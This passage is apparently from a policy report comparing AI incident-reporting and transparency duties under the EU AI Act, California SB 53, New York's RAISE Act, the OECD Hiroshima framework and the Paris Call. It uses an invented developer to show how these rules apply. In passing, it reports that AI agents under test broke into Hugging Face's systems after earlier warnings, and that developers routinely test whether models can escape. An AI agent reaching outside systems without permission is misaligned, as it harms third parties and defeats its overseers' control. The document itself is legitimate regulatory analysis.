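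A shared reporting form would save work from 2027, when a developer may have to notify authorities in the EU, California and New York about the same event. The developer would still have to determine whether the event qualifies as reportable in each place. Authorities everywhere need much the same facts: which model was involved, what it did, who was harmed and how the company responded. A shared form could build on the European Commission's efforts to align its incident rules for high-risk systems, which have their own template, with the OECD's common reporting framework.

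Even a complete report may go no further than the authority that receives it. SB 53 lets California share incident reports with the federal government and other state bodies, but does not mention foreign regulators. Under Article 78 of the AI Act, the Commission can exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU only if it has suitable confidentiality arrangements with them. The Paris Call does not fill this gap, because neither the Commission nor the United States signed it. An alert system limited to the signatories would include France, the Netherlands and Finland but leave out the AI Office and the FBI, the authorities that the companies told directly about the July break-in.

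### Confidentiality, liability and over-reporting

Companies have good reason to be wary of wider sharing, because a prompt incident report may describe a weakness that nobody has yet repaired, and each new recipient adds to the risk of a leak. This is an argument for sharing in stages. In the first few days, Hugging Face needed to know whose agents had been inside its systems and what they had taken, not OpenAI's source code or training methods. Other authorities could receive a similarly short alert first, then the technical details once the flaw is fixed.

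Liability is harder to deal with. Under the Commission's template, as act legal notes, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. But that does not stop a regulator from using the facts in the report, and California has since sued OpenAI over the break-in. Lawyers will therefore tend to advise companies to report late and say little. Legislators could bar the use of the report itself as evidence but let investigators prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. A broader immunity would probably produce franker reports, but it would also let a careless company protect itself by confessing quickly.

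*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that existing proposals for such systems have different and sometimes conflicting designs and goals. The EU asks the same office to pursue both learning and accountability, which conflict. Learning requires reports on near misses, which a system can encourage by promising mild treatment, but accountability requires evidence that supports penalties.

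Lowering the threshold to include every test in which a model gets past a barrier could lead to over-reporting. Developers run such tests constantly, many of them to find out whether a model can escape. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office in 2027. Even with these posts, the Office could not investigate thousands of minor escapes, and an important report might go unread.

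But requiring reports only after serious harm also delays warnings. Under the EU Code, near misses connected with a serious incident belong in the report on that incident, but they do not require separate reports. The May and June warnings would therefore have reached the AI Office only after the agents had broken into another company. A narrower rule could require a brief notice whenever a model reaches outside systems without permission and the developer decides to let the test continue. This could cover such warnings without overwhelming the Office with reports. The decision of 27 June would have required a notice two weeks before the intrusion began. That notice might not have changed anything, since OpenAI's own staff already had the alert and the AI Office could not yet order the company to stop.

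## Public reporting under the Hiroshima process and under law

Authorities keep most incident reports confidential, so outsiders learn about a developer's safety practices mainly from what it publishes. Under the voluntary Hiroshima reporting framework, organisations answer an OECD questionnaire about how they apply the G7's Hiroshima code, and the OECD posts the answers online. The AI Act and SB 53 require documents on many of the same subjects, although some go only to a regulator.

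### From the code to a questionnaire

In the Trento Declaration of March 2024, the G7 returned to its promise of monitoring tools, and under Italy's presidency that year it asked the OECD to develop a mechanism, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page. The OECD ran a pilot that summer and launched the framework on 7 February 2025, in time for the Paris AI summit.

The questionnaire follows the code's eleven actions. Developers should:

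1. identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life
2. find and deal with vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release
3. publicly report what their systems can and cannot do, and which uses are appropriate
4. share information and report incidents
5. adopt and disclose policies on governance and risk management
6. invest in security, including protection against insiders
7. develop ways to identify AI-generated content, such as watermarks
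8. prioritise research on safety and on risks to society
9. prioritise systems that address major problems, such as climate change and health
10. help to develop and adopt international technical standards
11. manage data quality and protect personal data and intellectual property

Under the third action, developers should also publish a transparency report for every significant new release. The OECD questionnaire does not replace those reports, because it mainly covers how an organisation works rather than what a particular model can do.

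### Who reports and who checks

The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, consisted mostly of open questions. The current version, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, has 31 numbered questions in seven sections and combines tick boxes with space for explanations. Respondents state whether they develop models, build applications or use AI systems, and the OECD marks which questions suit each role.

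Several of the OECD's questions draw on other initiatives. For example, the OECD asks how an organisation sets thresholds for severe risks and cites the Seoul commitments as one approach. It also asks whether AI safety institutes take part in red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and whether the organisation publishes the kind of usage statistics that companies promised in New Delhi. Respondents can list the EU Code as one of the standards they use.

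*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology in Washington, explains that participants must come from a member country of the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or from a jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD's AI Recommendation. These rules excluded organisations in 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates. Two Emirati developers, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, had signed the Seoul commitments but could not take part in the reporting framework.

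Participants confirm that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that each participant is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links. They do not check whether the answers are true. The OECD can ask for supporting information that stays private, but it publishes the reports in full. It also uses a Hiroshima "brand" to list participants that have committed to the code, and says the brand is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance.

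The OECD can remove an organisation that misses an annual report, knowingly gives inaccurate information or acts differently from what it reported. Since OECD staff do not check the substance of reports, they would probably learn of a false answer only if a journalist, employee or regulator exposed it.

### Participation so far

The OECD published 19 reports in spring 2025 and had 25 by the end of the year. The OECD (2025) listed Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the participants. Version 2.0 of the reporting framework followed on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The OECD (2026) listed more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI and the Paris transport operator RATP. Anthropic and Google were not on the list, though they could still report later.

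Organisations submitted 31 reports between June and September 2026, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. The OECD's next analysis will include reports submitted by 15 January 2027. Participation is growing, but the number of reports is a poor measure of how well the framework covers frontier AI, because many participants only build applications or use other companies' models.

### What the first reports contained

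The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analysed the 20 reports available when it was written in 2025. The OECD's summary of the results, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, states that developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Consumer companies published documents about their models, while suppliers to businesses disclosed information mainly in contracts. Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but few had gone beyond trials of watermarks and similar tools. Several participants said that preparing their reports had improved communication among their technical, legal and executive staff. The OECD took the answers as given, so its findings describe what organisations reported, not necessarily what they did.

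Bogen and colleagues were more critical. They reviewed 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed companies, civil society groups and people who had designed the framework. They recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack, so the survey may not represent the wider AI community. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all submitted reports, donate to Brookings.

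The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on specific models. Few reports gave figures, such as error rates, that would show whether a safeguard worked. Most did not clearly separate measures already in place from planned ones. Some of the large model developers, which had the most capacity to give detail, mainly pointed readers to their own published policies.

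These results fell short of the original aim. At the launch, *OECD launches voluntary reporting framework on AI risk management practices* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Inside Global Tech, described the planned reports as "standardized and comparable". Bogen and colleagues recommended different guidance for different roles and a mix of structured and open questions, and version 2.0 has both.

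The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* finds that 26 of the 31 organisations that reported in 2026 build or use AI agents. Twenty of those 26 have specific practices for identifying risks from agents, and eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach. These counts would have been harder to produce from the first version's open answers.

But ticking a box is also easier than describing a practice convincingly. In early July 2026, a company in OpenAI's position could have ticked the boxes for isolated test environments and monitoring, and its agents would still have broken into Hugging Face a few days later.

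### What the law requires companies to document

Of the EU's documents on general-purpose models, only the summary of training content must always be public. The rest go mainly to authorities, to businesses that build on the model or, for safety frameworks and model reports, to the AI Office.

California relies more on publication. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, and every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model. The report covers matters such as intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators were involved.

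The table compares the three regimes on five subjects, and its last row gives the consequences of a false statement. "Public" means anyone can read the answer.

| | Hiroshima reporting framework | EU AI Act and Codes | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | General methods and thresholds; public | Detailed assessment of each systemic-risk model; AI Office, with public summaries where needed | Methods in the framework and a summary for each new model; public |
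| Security | Controls on access, weights and insiders; public | Security measures for systemic-risk models; AI Office | Protection of unreleased model weights; public, with redactions |
| Incidents | Procedures for handling and sharing them; public | Each serious incident; AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Each critical safety incident; Office of Emergency Services |
| Content marking | Labels, watermarks and detection tools in use; public | Marking itself is a duty; users see the labels and authorities supervise | Not covered |
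| Training data | How the organisation informs others about its sources; public | Summary for the public; fuller documentation for authorities on request | Not covered |
| Consequence of a false statement | Possible removal from the OECD's list | Fine for a misleading answer to a formal request; elsewhere, possible evidence of a breach | Up to $1 million for a large developer's materially false statement about catastrophic risk or its framework |

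The regimes differ most on incident reporting. The OECD asks whether an organisation has procedures for receiving, recording and sharing incident reports, so a company can answer every question without mentioning any incident. European and Californian authorities require an account of the incident itself.

The OECD asks companies to describe how they mark content, whereas Article 50 of the AI Act sets legal requirements. Most of Article 50 has applied since August 2026, but legislators postponed the duty to mark content in a machine-readable way, as the compliance company Dastra notes. In *The EU AI Act’s draft Code of Practice on marking and labelling*, the law firm Kennedys expected a separate EU code on marking to become the main practical benchmark. A company could describe its watermarks accurately to the OECD without meeting that benchmark.

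A false answer to the OECD can have legal consequences. SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks, and the ban is not limited to documents the law requires. A large developer that misrepresented such risks in its OECD report could therefore face a penalty in California, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The ban would not cover a false claim about watermarks or privacy.

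In Europe, the Commission could put the same question to the company in a formal request and fine it for a misleading reply. Companies also sometimes fail to publish what the law requires, and missing training-data summaries were behind some of the August 2026 copyright requests. But the AI Office could demand an explanation, which the OECD has no power to do.

### One evidence file for several readers

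A developer could avoid much duplicated work by preparing each document from a single internal file. *Bridging frameworks*, an OECD article by Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter of the French AI safety centre CeSIA, estimates that 80% of the questions in version 2.0 concern matters that the AI Act or the EU Code also covers. It rates 58% of those questions, or a little under half of the whole questionnaire, as strongly or partially aligned with the EU requirements.

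Suppose a developer tests whether a new model can carry out cyberattacks. The developer would record the version tested, the safeguards in place, the methods and scores, who ran the test, and who approved the release and why. It could use nearly all of this in its report to the AI Office. In California's transparency report, it would summarise the assessment and the result. In its OECD report, it would tick the testing methods it used and describe how it generally decides to release a model, probably without giving the score.

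The same approach works for governance. According to *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from DG CNECT, the Commission's technology department, signatories must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. A chart of who holds each one would also answer most of the OECD's question about which bodies govern AI risk and who is ultimately accountable, and would help with the governance section of a Californian framework.

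Companies have begun to match their existing work to the legal requirements. In July 2026, OpenAI outlined how its safety, security and transparency practices align with the EU Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

A company can reuse evidence from its legal documents in its OECD report more easily than the reverse. It may state in the OECD report that it uses outside red teams, but the AI Office needs to know what those teams found in a particular model. A company that has prepared only the OECD report would still have most of its EU compliance work to do.

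Even with a complete file, a developer still needs separate documents. The OECD publishes its reports in full, so the developer cannot paste in material about security weaknesses that it gave the AI Office in confidence. It has to decide what is safe to publish, and its Californian framework may need different redactions. The timing also differs, because a yearly OECD report may miss several new models, while the legal documents have to keep up with each release and incident.

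Definitions of risk also differ. A cyberattack causing $200 million in damage could count as a systemic risk in Europe but would fall below SB 53's $1 billion threshold for property damage. The OECD lets each organisation describe its own thresholds. The file should therefore record the expected harm itself, not just one regime's legal label for it.

Public reports should also record the judgements behind the tests. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that developers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, but that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. The OECD already asks developers who can approve a release, what evidence those people need and how they interpret the limits of their metrics. Careful answers would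 disclose some of these choices and could help the AI Office ask more specific questions about individual models.

### What voluntary reporting adds to the law

For a large developer that sells in Europe and California, the OECD report probably adds little public information about catastrophic risk. The developer already publishes a framework under California's SB 53, and the state can penalise it for not following that framework. The OECD report is more useful on subjects that SB 53 leaves out, such as privacy, content marking and research on the social effects of AI.

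Reporting under the Hiroshima process adds more where no law requires public reporting. Most countries do not require frontier developers to publish safety information, and the American state laws reserve their main duties for large companies. Six of the 24 organisations that Bogen and colleagues studied had fewer than 250 employees, and three of those had fewer than ten. A business choosing an AI supplier may learn something from a small firm's report, which no regulator would have requested.

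A common set of questions also makes organisations in different countries easier to compare. Paula Goldman of the software company Salesforce argues in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* that conflicting definitions of risk and transparency make compliance harder. Salesforce contributed to version 2.0 and has an interest in a format that suits it, but any company that sells in several markets faces the same problem.

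Some academic work supports using the Hiroshima code as a common base. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) compares the code with national rules across the G7 and finds a high degree of interoperability. However, it mainly compares principles. Two countries can agree that developers should assess risks and still require quite different documents as proof.

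### The case against unverified reports

The main objection to the framework is that companies do extra work to produce claims that nobody checks, and gain credibility from publishing them. Bogen and colleagues warn that readers and participants may come to see the reports as another compliance task or a public relations exercise. Some smaller developers have already mixed useful content with promotion in their reports.

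The extra work should be modest for companies that have prepared the EU documents, but it could be a real burden for small firms without compliance staff. In version 2.0, the OECD invites participants to estimate the staff time and annual cost of their compliance, and these estimates may eventually show how large the burden is.

The more serious problem is that companies may gain credibility they haven't earned. A customer may see a company's logo on an OECD page and miss the statement that the listing is not a certificate. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments could count a meaningful report in a company's favour when they buy AI systems. This would encourage participation, but it would also increase the reward for impressive answers that nobody has checked.

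Participants strongly oppose ranking the reports because they think it would punish honesty and discourage others from joining. Their concern is reasonable, since a company that admits to a weakness could score below one that hides it. A better first step would be to show which answers an outsider has checked. Bogen and colleagues recommend disclosing who audited each part of a report, when, and what they found. Version 2.0 has no question about this, but the OECD could easily add one. Governments could then give credit only for the audited parts.

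### Japan's light statute and its limits

Japan has relied on this combination more than any other country. It launched the Hiroshima process during its G7 presidency, then passed its AI Act, which took full effect on 1 September 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）*. Because the Act only lets the government investigate and advise, voluntary reports have supplied details that the statute does not require.

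Japanese organisations submitted nine of the first 24 reports under the framework, more than organisations from any other country. Hitachi filed 18 pages and ABEJA, a medium-sized AI company, filed ten, according to the annex by Bogen and colleagues. On its *Reporting Framework* page, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications promotes reporting as a way to improve both transparency and companies' internal coordination. Japan's example suggests that an active government can persuade companies to report without threatening to fine them, though national pride in the Hiroshima process may have helped.

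Japan's experience is less encouraging on frontier risks, because many of the models that worry its government come from abroad. In a June 2026 draft of its AI plan, the government warned of growing cyberattacks, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind, and proposed closer cooperation with foreign agencies and developers, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. In August it urged AI companies, including foreign ones operating in Japan, to disclose their training data, according to The Japan Times' *Government urges AI firms to disclose learning data* (2026). Both measures depend on the companies' cooperation.

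The Japanese government is preparing to change its AI law. On 11 November a Cabinet Office working group discussed a draft that would require companies with AI above a certain capability level to take safety measures and report to the state, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). Under the draft, the state could issue recommendations, then orders backed by penalties. On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel outlined a bill to strengthen the state's powers and introduce penalties, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026).

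Published answers could never have given Japan the power to order a developer to fix a dangerous model, so the bill does not prove that voluntary reporting failed at what the OECD designed it to do. If the bill passes, developers of the most capable models would report to the Japanese state and could reuse that evidence in their OECD reports. Smaller companies like ABEJA may well stay below the new threshold, and for them the voluntary report could remain the main public account of how they manage risk.

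## Where legal duties and voluntary promises diverge or conflict

A developer with both legal duties and voluntary commitments can face duplication, gaps or conflict. Duplication occurs when a law and a voluntary text call for the same thing. For example, SB 53 and the Paris Call both call for developers to disclose the risks of their models. A gap occurs when only one of them covers a subject, such as copyright, which is in the AI Act but not the Paris Call. A conflict occurs only when a developer cannot comply with one without violating the other.

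A true conflict arises only when one text forbids what another requires. Such conflicts are rare because most rules on frontier AI set minimums, and a company that meets the strictest usually meets the others too. The EU Code has signatories keep the documentation for each model version for ten years, according to the National Law Review's *The EU's Voluntary GPAI Code* (2025). SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted originals of their published documents for five years. A company that keeps both sets of documents for ten years satisfies both rules. AI laws contain few prohibitions that could create a conflict, so conflicts are more likely to come from older laws on confidentiality, personal data, competition and exports.

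### Which models and companies the rules cover

Most of the laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a rough measure of its capability. Developers can estimate this number before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

| | Models | Companies | Stages | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations; the Commission can designate others | Any size | Notice during development; other duties mainly once the model is on the market | Safety, security, fundamental rights, copyright |
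| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations | All developers of such models; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | From the start of training, including internal use | Catastrophic risk |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California, if developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Same as California | Same as California, from January 2027 | Catastrophic risk |
| South Korea AI Basic Act, safety duties | Above 10²⁶ operations, with further criteria | AI businesses serving the Korean market | Throughout the model's life | Safety |
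| Paris Call | "Frontier models", undefined | Signatories | Includes training and internal use | Safety and security |

The EU also has a lower threshold. The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, images or video. At 10²⁵, the AI Act presumes systemic risk. *Art. 52 AI Act*, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that the model will reach it. The provider can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but the extra duties apply unless the Commission agrees.

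The 10²⁵ threshold dates from 2023, and more models cross it as developers use more computing power. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* page describes the threshold as "currently under review". The Commission can change it by delegated act, without a new law. Raising it to 10²⁶ would match the American threshold, but the extra safety duties would no longer apply to models between the two levels unless the Commission designated them individually.

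California and New York count the computing power used for later fine-tuning, as well as for the original training run, toward their threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers above that threshold with revenue of $500 million or less do not need a safety framework, but they must still follow the rules on transparency reports, critical incidents and misleading statements. They face no civil penalties for breaking these rules, because both the copy of SB 53 archived by AGORA and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) apply those penalties only to large developers.

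The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, lists South Korea's further criteria: the model uses state-of-the-art technology and could broadly affect fundamental rights. In *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, Jie (2026) reported that when the law took effect in January 2026, the Korean government believed no existing model, domestic or foreign, met the criteria. The frontier safety duties therefore seem to have applied to nobody at first.

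The voluntary texts have no numerical tests. The G7 described "advanced" AI only loosely, probably to leave room for future advances, according to Habuka and Socol de la Osa. The Paris Call does not define "frontier models". Its signatories include Hugging Face, best known for hosting other people's models, and Synthesia, which makes AI video tools, so it is unclear whether the promises for "developers of frontier models" apply to every company that signed. Google and Meta develop frontier models but did not sign.

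### Training and internal use

Companies often use a model themselves before they release it. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before its public release. Legal duties and voluntary promises differ more over this period than over what happens after release.

Laws in California and New York expressly cover internal use. A large developer must describe in its safety framework how it reviews risks before using a model extensively in-house. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Under the Paris Call, developers also commit to being able to restrict, pause or shut down models during training and internal use.

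The AI Act is much less clear about whether it applies before a model's release. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page says the Act does not cover research, development and prototyping before release. Yet the Commission also requires a company to notify it once the company knows that a model in development will be among the most advanced, which can be well before release.

Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, argues that the Act covers most internal use. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". For general-purpose models, it refers only to placing them on the market. But developers rarely use a bare model. They connect it to tools and data and give it permission to act, which makes it part of a system. Under one of the Act's recitals, a model also counts as on the market once its provider puts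 that system into service. On this reading, the Act leaves out only work that precedes internal use, and models or systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo points out that it would be odd if the Act could cover weaker AI systems used in-house but not the most capable ones.

The same recital exempts some purely internal processes, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) limits the exemption to models without systemic risk. This supports Pistillo's conclusion for the most capable models but does not settle it, because the Commission's guidance is not binding and the Act's exclusion for research before release still applies.

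Pistillo's argument also depends on where people use the model and its output. It is strong for a model that does everyday work for a company's staff in Paris or Dublin, but much weaker if everyone who uses the model or its output is in California.

### Subjects and exclusions

The California and New York laws cover only catastrophic risk, while the AI Act also requires a copyright policy and counts harm to fundamental rights as a systemic risk. The Hiroshima code also covers personal data and intellectual property. The Paris Call is about safety and security, so a company could infringe copyright when training a model and still keep every promise in it.

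The AI Act excludes AI systems that are placed on the market or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, *Article 2*. A system sold to both armies and ordinary businesses is therefore not fully exempt. According to a post on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, national security is hard to separate from public security in practice, so the limits of the exclusion are uncertain.

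Neither American state's law counts risks from lawful federal government activity as catastrophic risks. The Paris Call does not mention military use. The governments that signed it probably did not mean to open their armed forces' models to outside evaluators, but the text does not rule this out.

Research exemptions also vary. The AI Act excludes models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. New York exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models, but California has no such exemption. The difference matters little for now, since few universities could afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

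In the EU, the provider of a model with open weights, which anyone can download, may be exempt from some documentation duties if the licence is genuinely free and open. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary, and systemic-risk models get no exemption. California and New York have no exemption for open-weight models, and they treat publishing a model's weights as deploying it. Signatories of the Paris Call acknowledge both the benefits of open development and the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, but do not commit to any particular measure.

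### An invented developer

Suppose Larkfield, an invented company in San Francisco, trains a model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations in 2027. It earns $300 million a year, uses the model internally for three months and then sells it in the EU and California. It has signed the Paris Call.

Training the model uses four times the EU's compute threshold but less than half of California's. Larkfield must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross 10²⁵ operations, and it could learn this near the start of training if it planned a run of this size. California's SB 53 does not apply, but it would if Larkfield planned later training of more than 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which would bring the total above 10²⁶. Under the Paris Call, Larkfield has promised to be able to stop the model.

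During the three months of internal use, the Paris Call is the only one of the three texts that clearly covers what Larkfield does with the model, and nobody can fine Larkfield for breaking it. The AI Act may also apply, but if Larkfield has no staff in Europe, it has a good argument that the Act does not. Larkfield should still keep careful records, because once the model is on sale in the EU, it must assess systemic risks that stem from the model's development as well as its use.

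Selling the model in the EU gives Larkfield all the duties of a systemic-risk provider. It needs a representative in the Union before the model goes on sale, along with documentation, a copyright policy, a public training summary, risk assessments, security measures and a way to report serious incidents. It can sign the EU Code or show in another way that it complies. Its maximum fine is €15 million, because that is more than 3% of its turnover ($9 million). In California it can sell the same model without publishing anything under SB 53. But Larkfield has promised under the Paris Call to disclose the model's capabilities, limitations and known risks, which partly fills this gap.

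Now suppose Larkfield uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations and earns $2 billion a year. Its European duties hardly change, though its maximum fine rises to $60 million and it would find it harder to argue that its model is not among the most advanced. Its duties in California change much more. Larkfield becomes a frontier developer there when it begins a training run that it intends to take past 10²⁶ operations, and a large frontier developer if it also earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must publish and follow a safety framework, and protect employees who report catastrophic risks.

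During the three months of internal use, Larkfield must manage the risks as its framework describes and would probably send California one summary of its assessments. When it releases the model, it must publish a transparency report with the assessment results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Each violation could cost up to $1 million. Duplication has now replaced most of the gaps, because Larkfield must explain the same risks to the AI Office and the Californian public and has also promised to disclose them under the Paris Call.

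New York's RAISE Act may also apply. Larkfield did not plan to sell in New York, but the act covers models that operate even partly in the state. If Californian customers used the model in their New York offices, the larger Larkfield would probably have to file a disclosure statement with the state and help fund the state's AI office.

### Legal limits on sharing safety information

The Paris Call is most likely to conflict with other laws where it encourages signatories, including rival AI companies, to share safety information with one another.

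**Confidentiality.** Suppose a bank's AI agent, running on Larkfield's model, breaks into another company's computers. Larkfield's contract with the bank forbids Larkfield to disclose the bank's information. Such contracts usually allow disclosures required by law, so Larkfield could report a serious incident to the AI Office. This exception would not cover a warning to a rival developer, because the Paris Call is not legally binding. Larkfield would have to ask the bank's permission or describe only how the agent got in. It could also write future contracts to allow safety warnings.

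**Data protection.** Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal ground to pass on personal data, such as chat logs that identify a user who was planning an attack. A reporting duty in EU or member-state law can provide this ground, but a voluntary declaration or a Californian statute cannot. The company may be able to rely on its legitimate interests instead, after weighing them against the user's rights.

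A developer can usually report an incident and still protect personal data by leaving out the names. The form that SB 53 prescribes for incident reports covers only the date, why the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The Hiroshima code also asks developers both to share information about incidents and to protect personal data. Developers can be penalized for failing to protect that data. *The Illusion of International Consensus* (Schildkraut and Millar, 2023) describes how Italy's data protection authority banned a leading generative AI service in March 2023 and lifted the ban only after the provider met its immediate conditions.

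Competition law bars rivals from coordinating on matters such as prices, output or launch dates. Larkfield could normally tell a competitor about a dangerous flaw. It would take a greater legal risk if it added that the flaw would delay its next model by two months, because the competitor might then slow down or raise its prices. An agreement among developers to delay their models would be riskier still, even if they did it for safety. The Paris Call does not ask for such an agreement. Companies can reduce the risk by sharing only technical facts or by sending them through a public authority.

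Export controls restrict who may receive some sensitive technology. American rules can apply even when a company shows controlled technology to a foreign national in its own US office. Sharing a general warning is unlikely to be a problem, but sharing model weights or detailed results from weapons-related tests might be. An American signatory of the Paris Call could need a licence before sending such material to the government of Bahrain, which also signed. Public information is generally exempt, but publishing dangerous details to avoid the controls would defeat the purpose of sharing them.

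In each of these cases the law prevails and the company shares less. Sharing less does not clearly break the Paris Call, because the text Government.nl published does not firmly commit signatories to sharing details of particular incidents. That vagueness also makes it easy for a company to blame privacy or competition law when it would rather not share. Signatories could make that excuse harder to use by stating which law prevented them from sharing and what kind of information they left out.

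### Publishing results and shutting down models

Publishing the results of safety tests can help attackers, for example by revealing which requests get past a model's safeguards. But signatories of the Paris Call agreed to publish only "non-sensitive" findings, so they can withhold dangerous details without breaking that promise.

SB 53 has a similar exception but makes it harder to abuse. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can. The Paris Call has no such requirement, so readers may not know that something is missing.

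The promise to be able to shut models down seems more likely to cause a conflict. A hospital may have built Larkfield's model into its appointment system under a contract that guarantees 99.9% availability. Larkfield promised in Paris only to build a way to switch the model off, which does not break this contract. Switching the model off could break it, but the Call does not specify when a developer must do so. The Call's examples also include restrictions and pauses, so Larkfield might disable a dangerous function and keep the appointment system running.

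Larkfield can resolve most of the remaining difficulty in advance if its contract with the hospital lets it suspend the service for safety reasons and provides for a backup. Without such a clause, it might have to compensate the hospital for a voluntary shutdown. It would have a better defence if the Commission had ordered it to withdraw the model. A sudden shutdown can also be dangerous, because cutting off a model that helps run a power grid could cause the kind of disruption that safety rules are meant to prevent.

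The Paris promise covers only operations within the developer's control. If Larkfield had released the model's weights, it could stop its own service but not the copies on other people's computers. It normally couldn't stop a model that an army ran on its own servers either.

### Conflicts between two laws

A company cannot resolve a conflict between two binding laws by interpreting one of them loosely. California's legislators anticipated one such conflict, so SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal government body. For instance, if a contract for a secret defence project barred Larkfield from publishing anything about a model, the company could follow the contract without breaking SB 53. New York's law has no equivalent clause, so Larkfield would have to argue there that federal law takes priority or that the state's redaction rules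 let it withhold enough to comply with the contract.

If Larkfield also sold the model to ordinary customers in Europe, the same contract would not excuse it from the AI Act. The Commission could demand technical information that American secrecy or export rules prevented Larkfield from handing over. Larkfield could apply for a US licence, or ask the Commission to accept other evidence that the model was safe. Schildkraut and Millar expected multinational companies either to follow the most prescriptive law or to block access in markets whose requirements they could not meet. Following the most prescriptive law would not help Larkfield, because the American rules would forbid what the Commission required. If neither government gave way, Larkfield might have to stop selling the model in the EU, and could still face a fine for withholding the information.

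## How companies choose, keep and are held to voluntary commitments

Developers choose which voluntary commitments to sign, and no regulator checks whether they keep most of them. Outsiders learn about compliance mainly from researchers who score companies' public documents and, more recently, from lawsuits over companies' statements about safety.

### Why companies sign or stay out

Signing a voluntary commitment is easy for a company that already does most of what it requires. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that companies had kept the eight commitments the White House obtained in 2023. The seven companies that signed that July scored 69% on average, while the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so the researchers suspect that the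 early signatories' existing practices were already closer to the commitments.

A signature can also help a company influence later rules. In an August 2025 letter, while California's legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI (2025) asked the state to treat developers as compliant if they signed a parallel framework such as the EU Code or made a safety agreement with a US federal agency. This request does not necessarily explain why OpenAI signed the Code, since signing already had advantages in Europe.

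Companies may also hope that a promise will make legislation seem unnecessary. The White House commitments were meant to last until regulations on the same issues came into force, and Congress has still not passed any. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that President Trump has so far encouraged the companies to police themselves. The hope of avoiding legislation is a weaker motive in Europe, where the law already exists, but it could become stronger in Washington because the Democrats who won control of Congress in November want to regulate AI.

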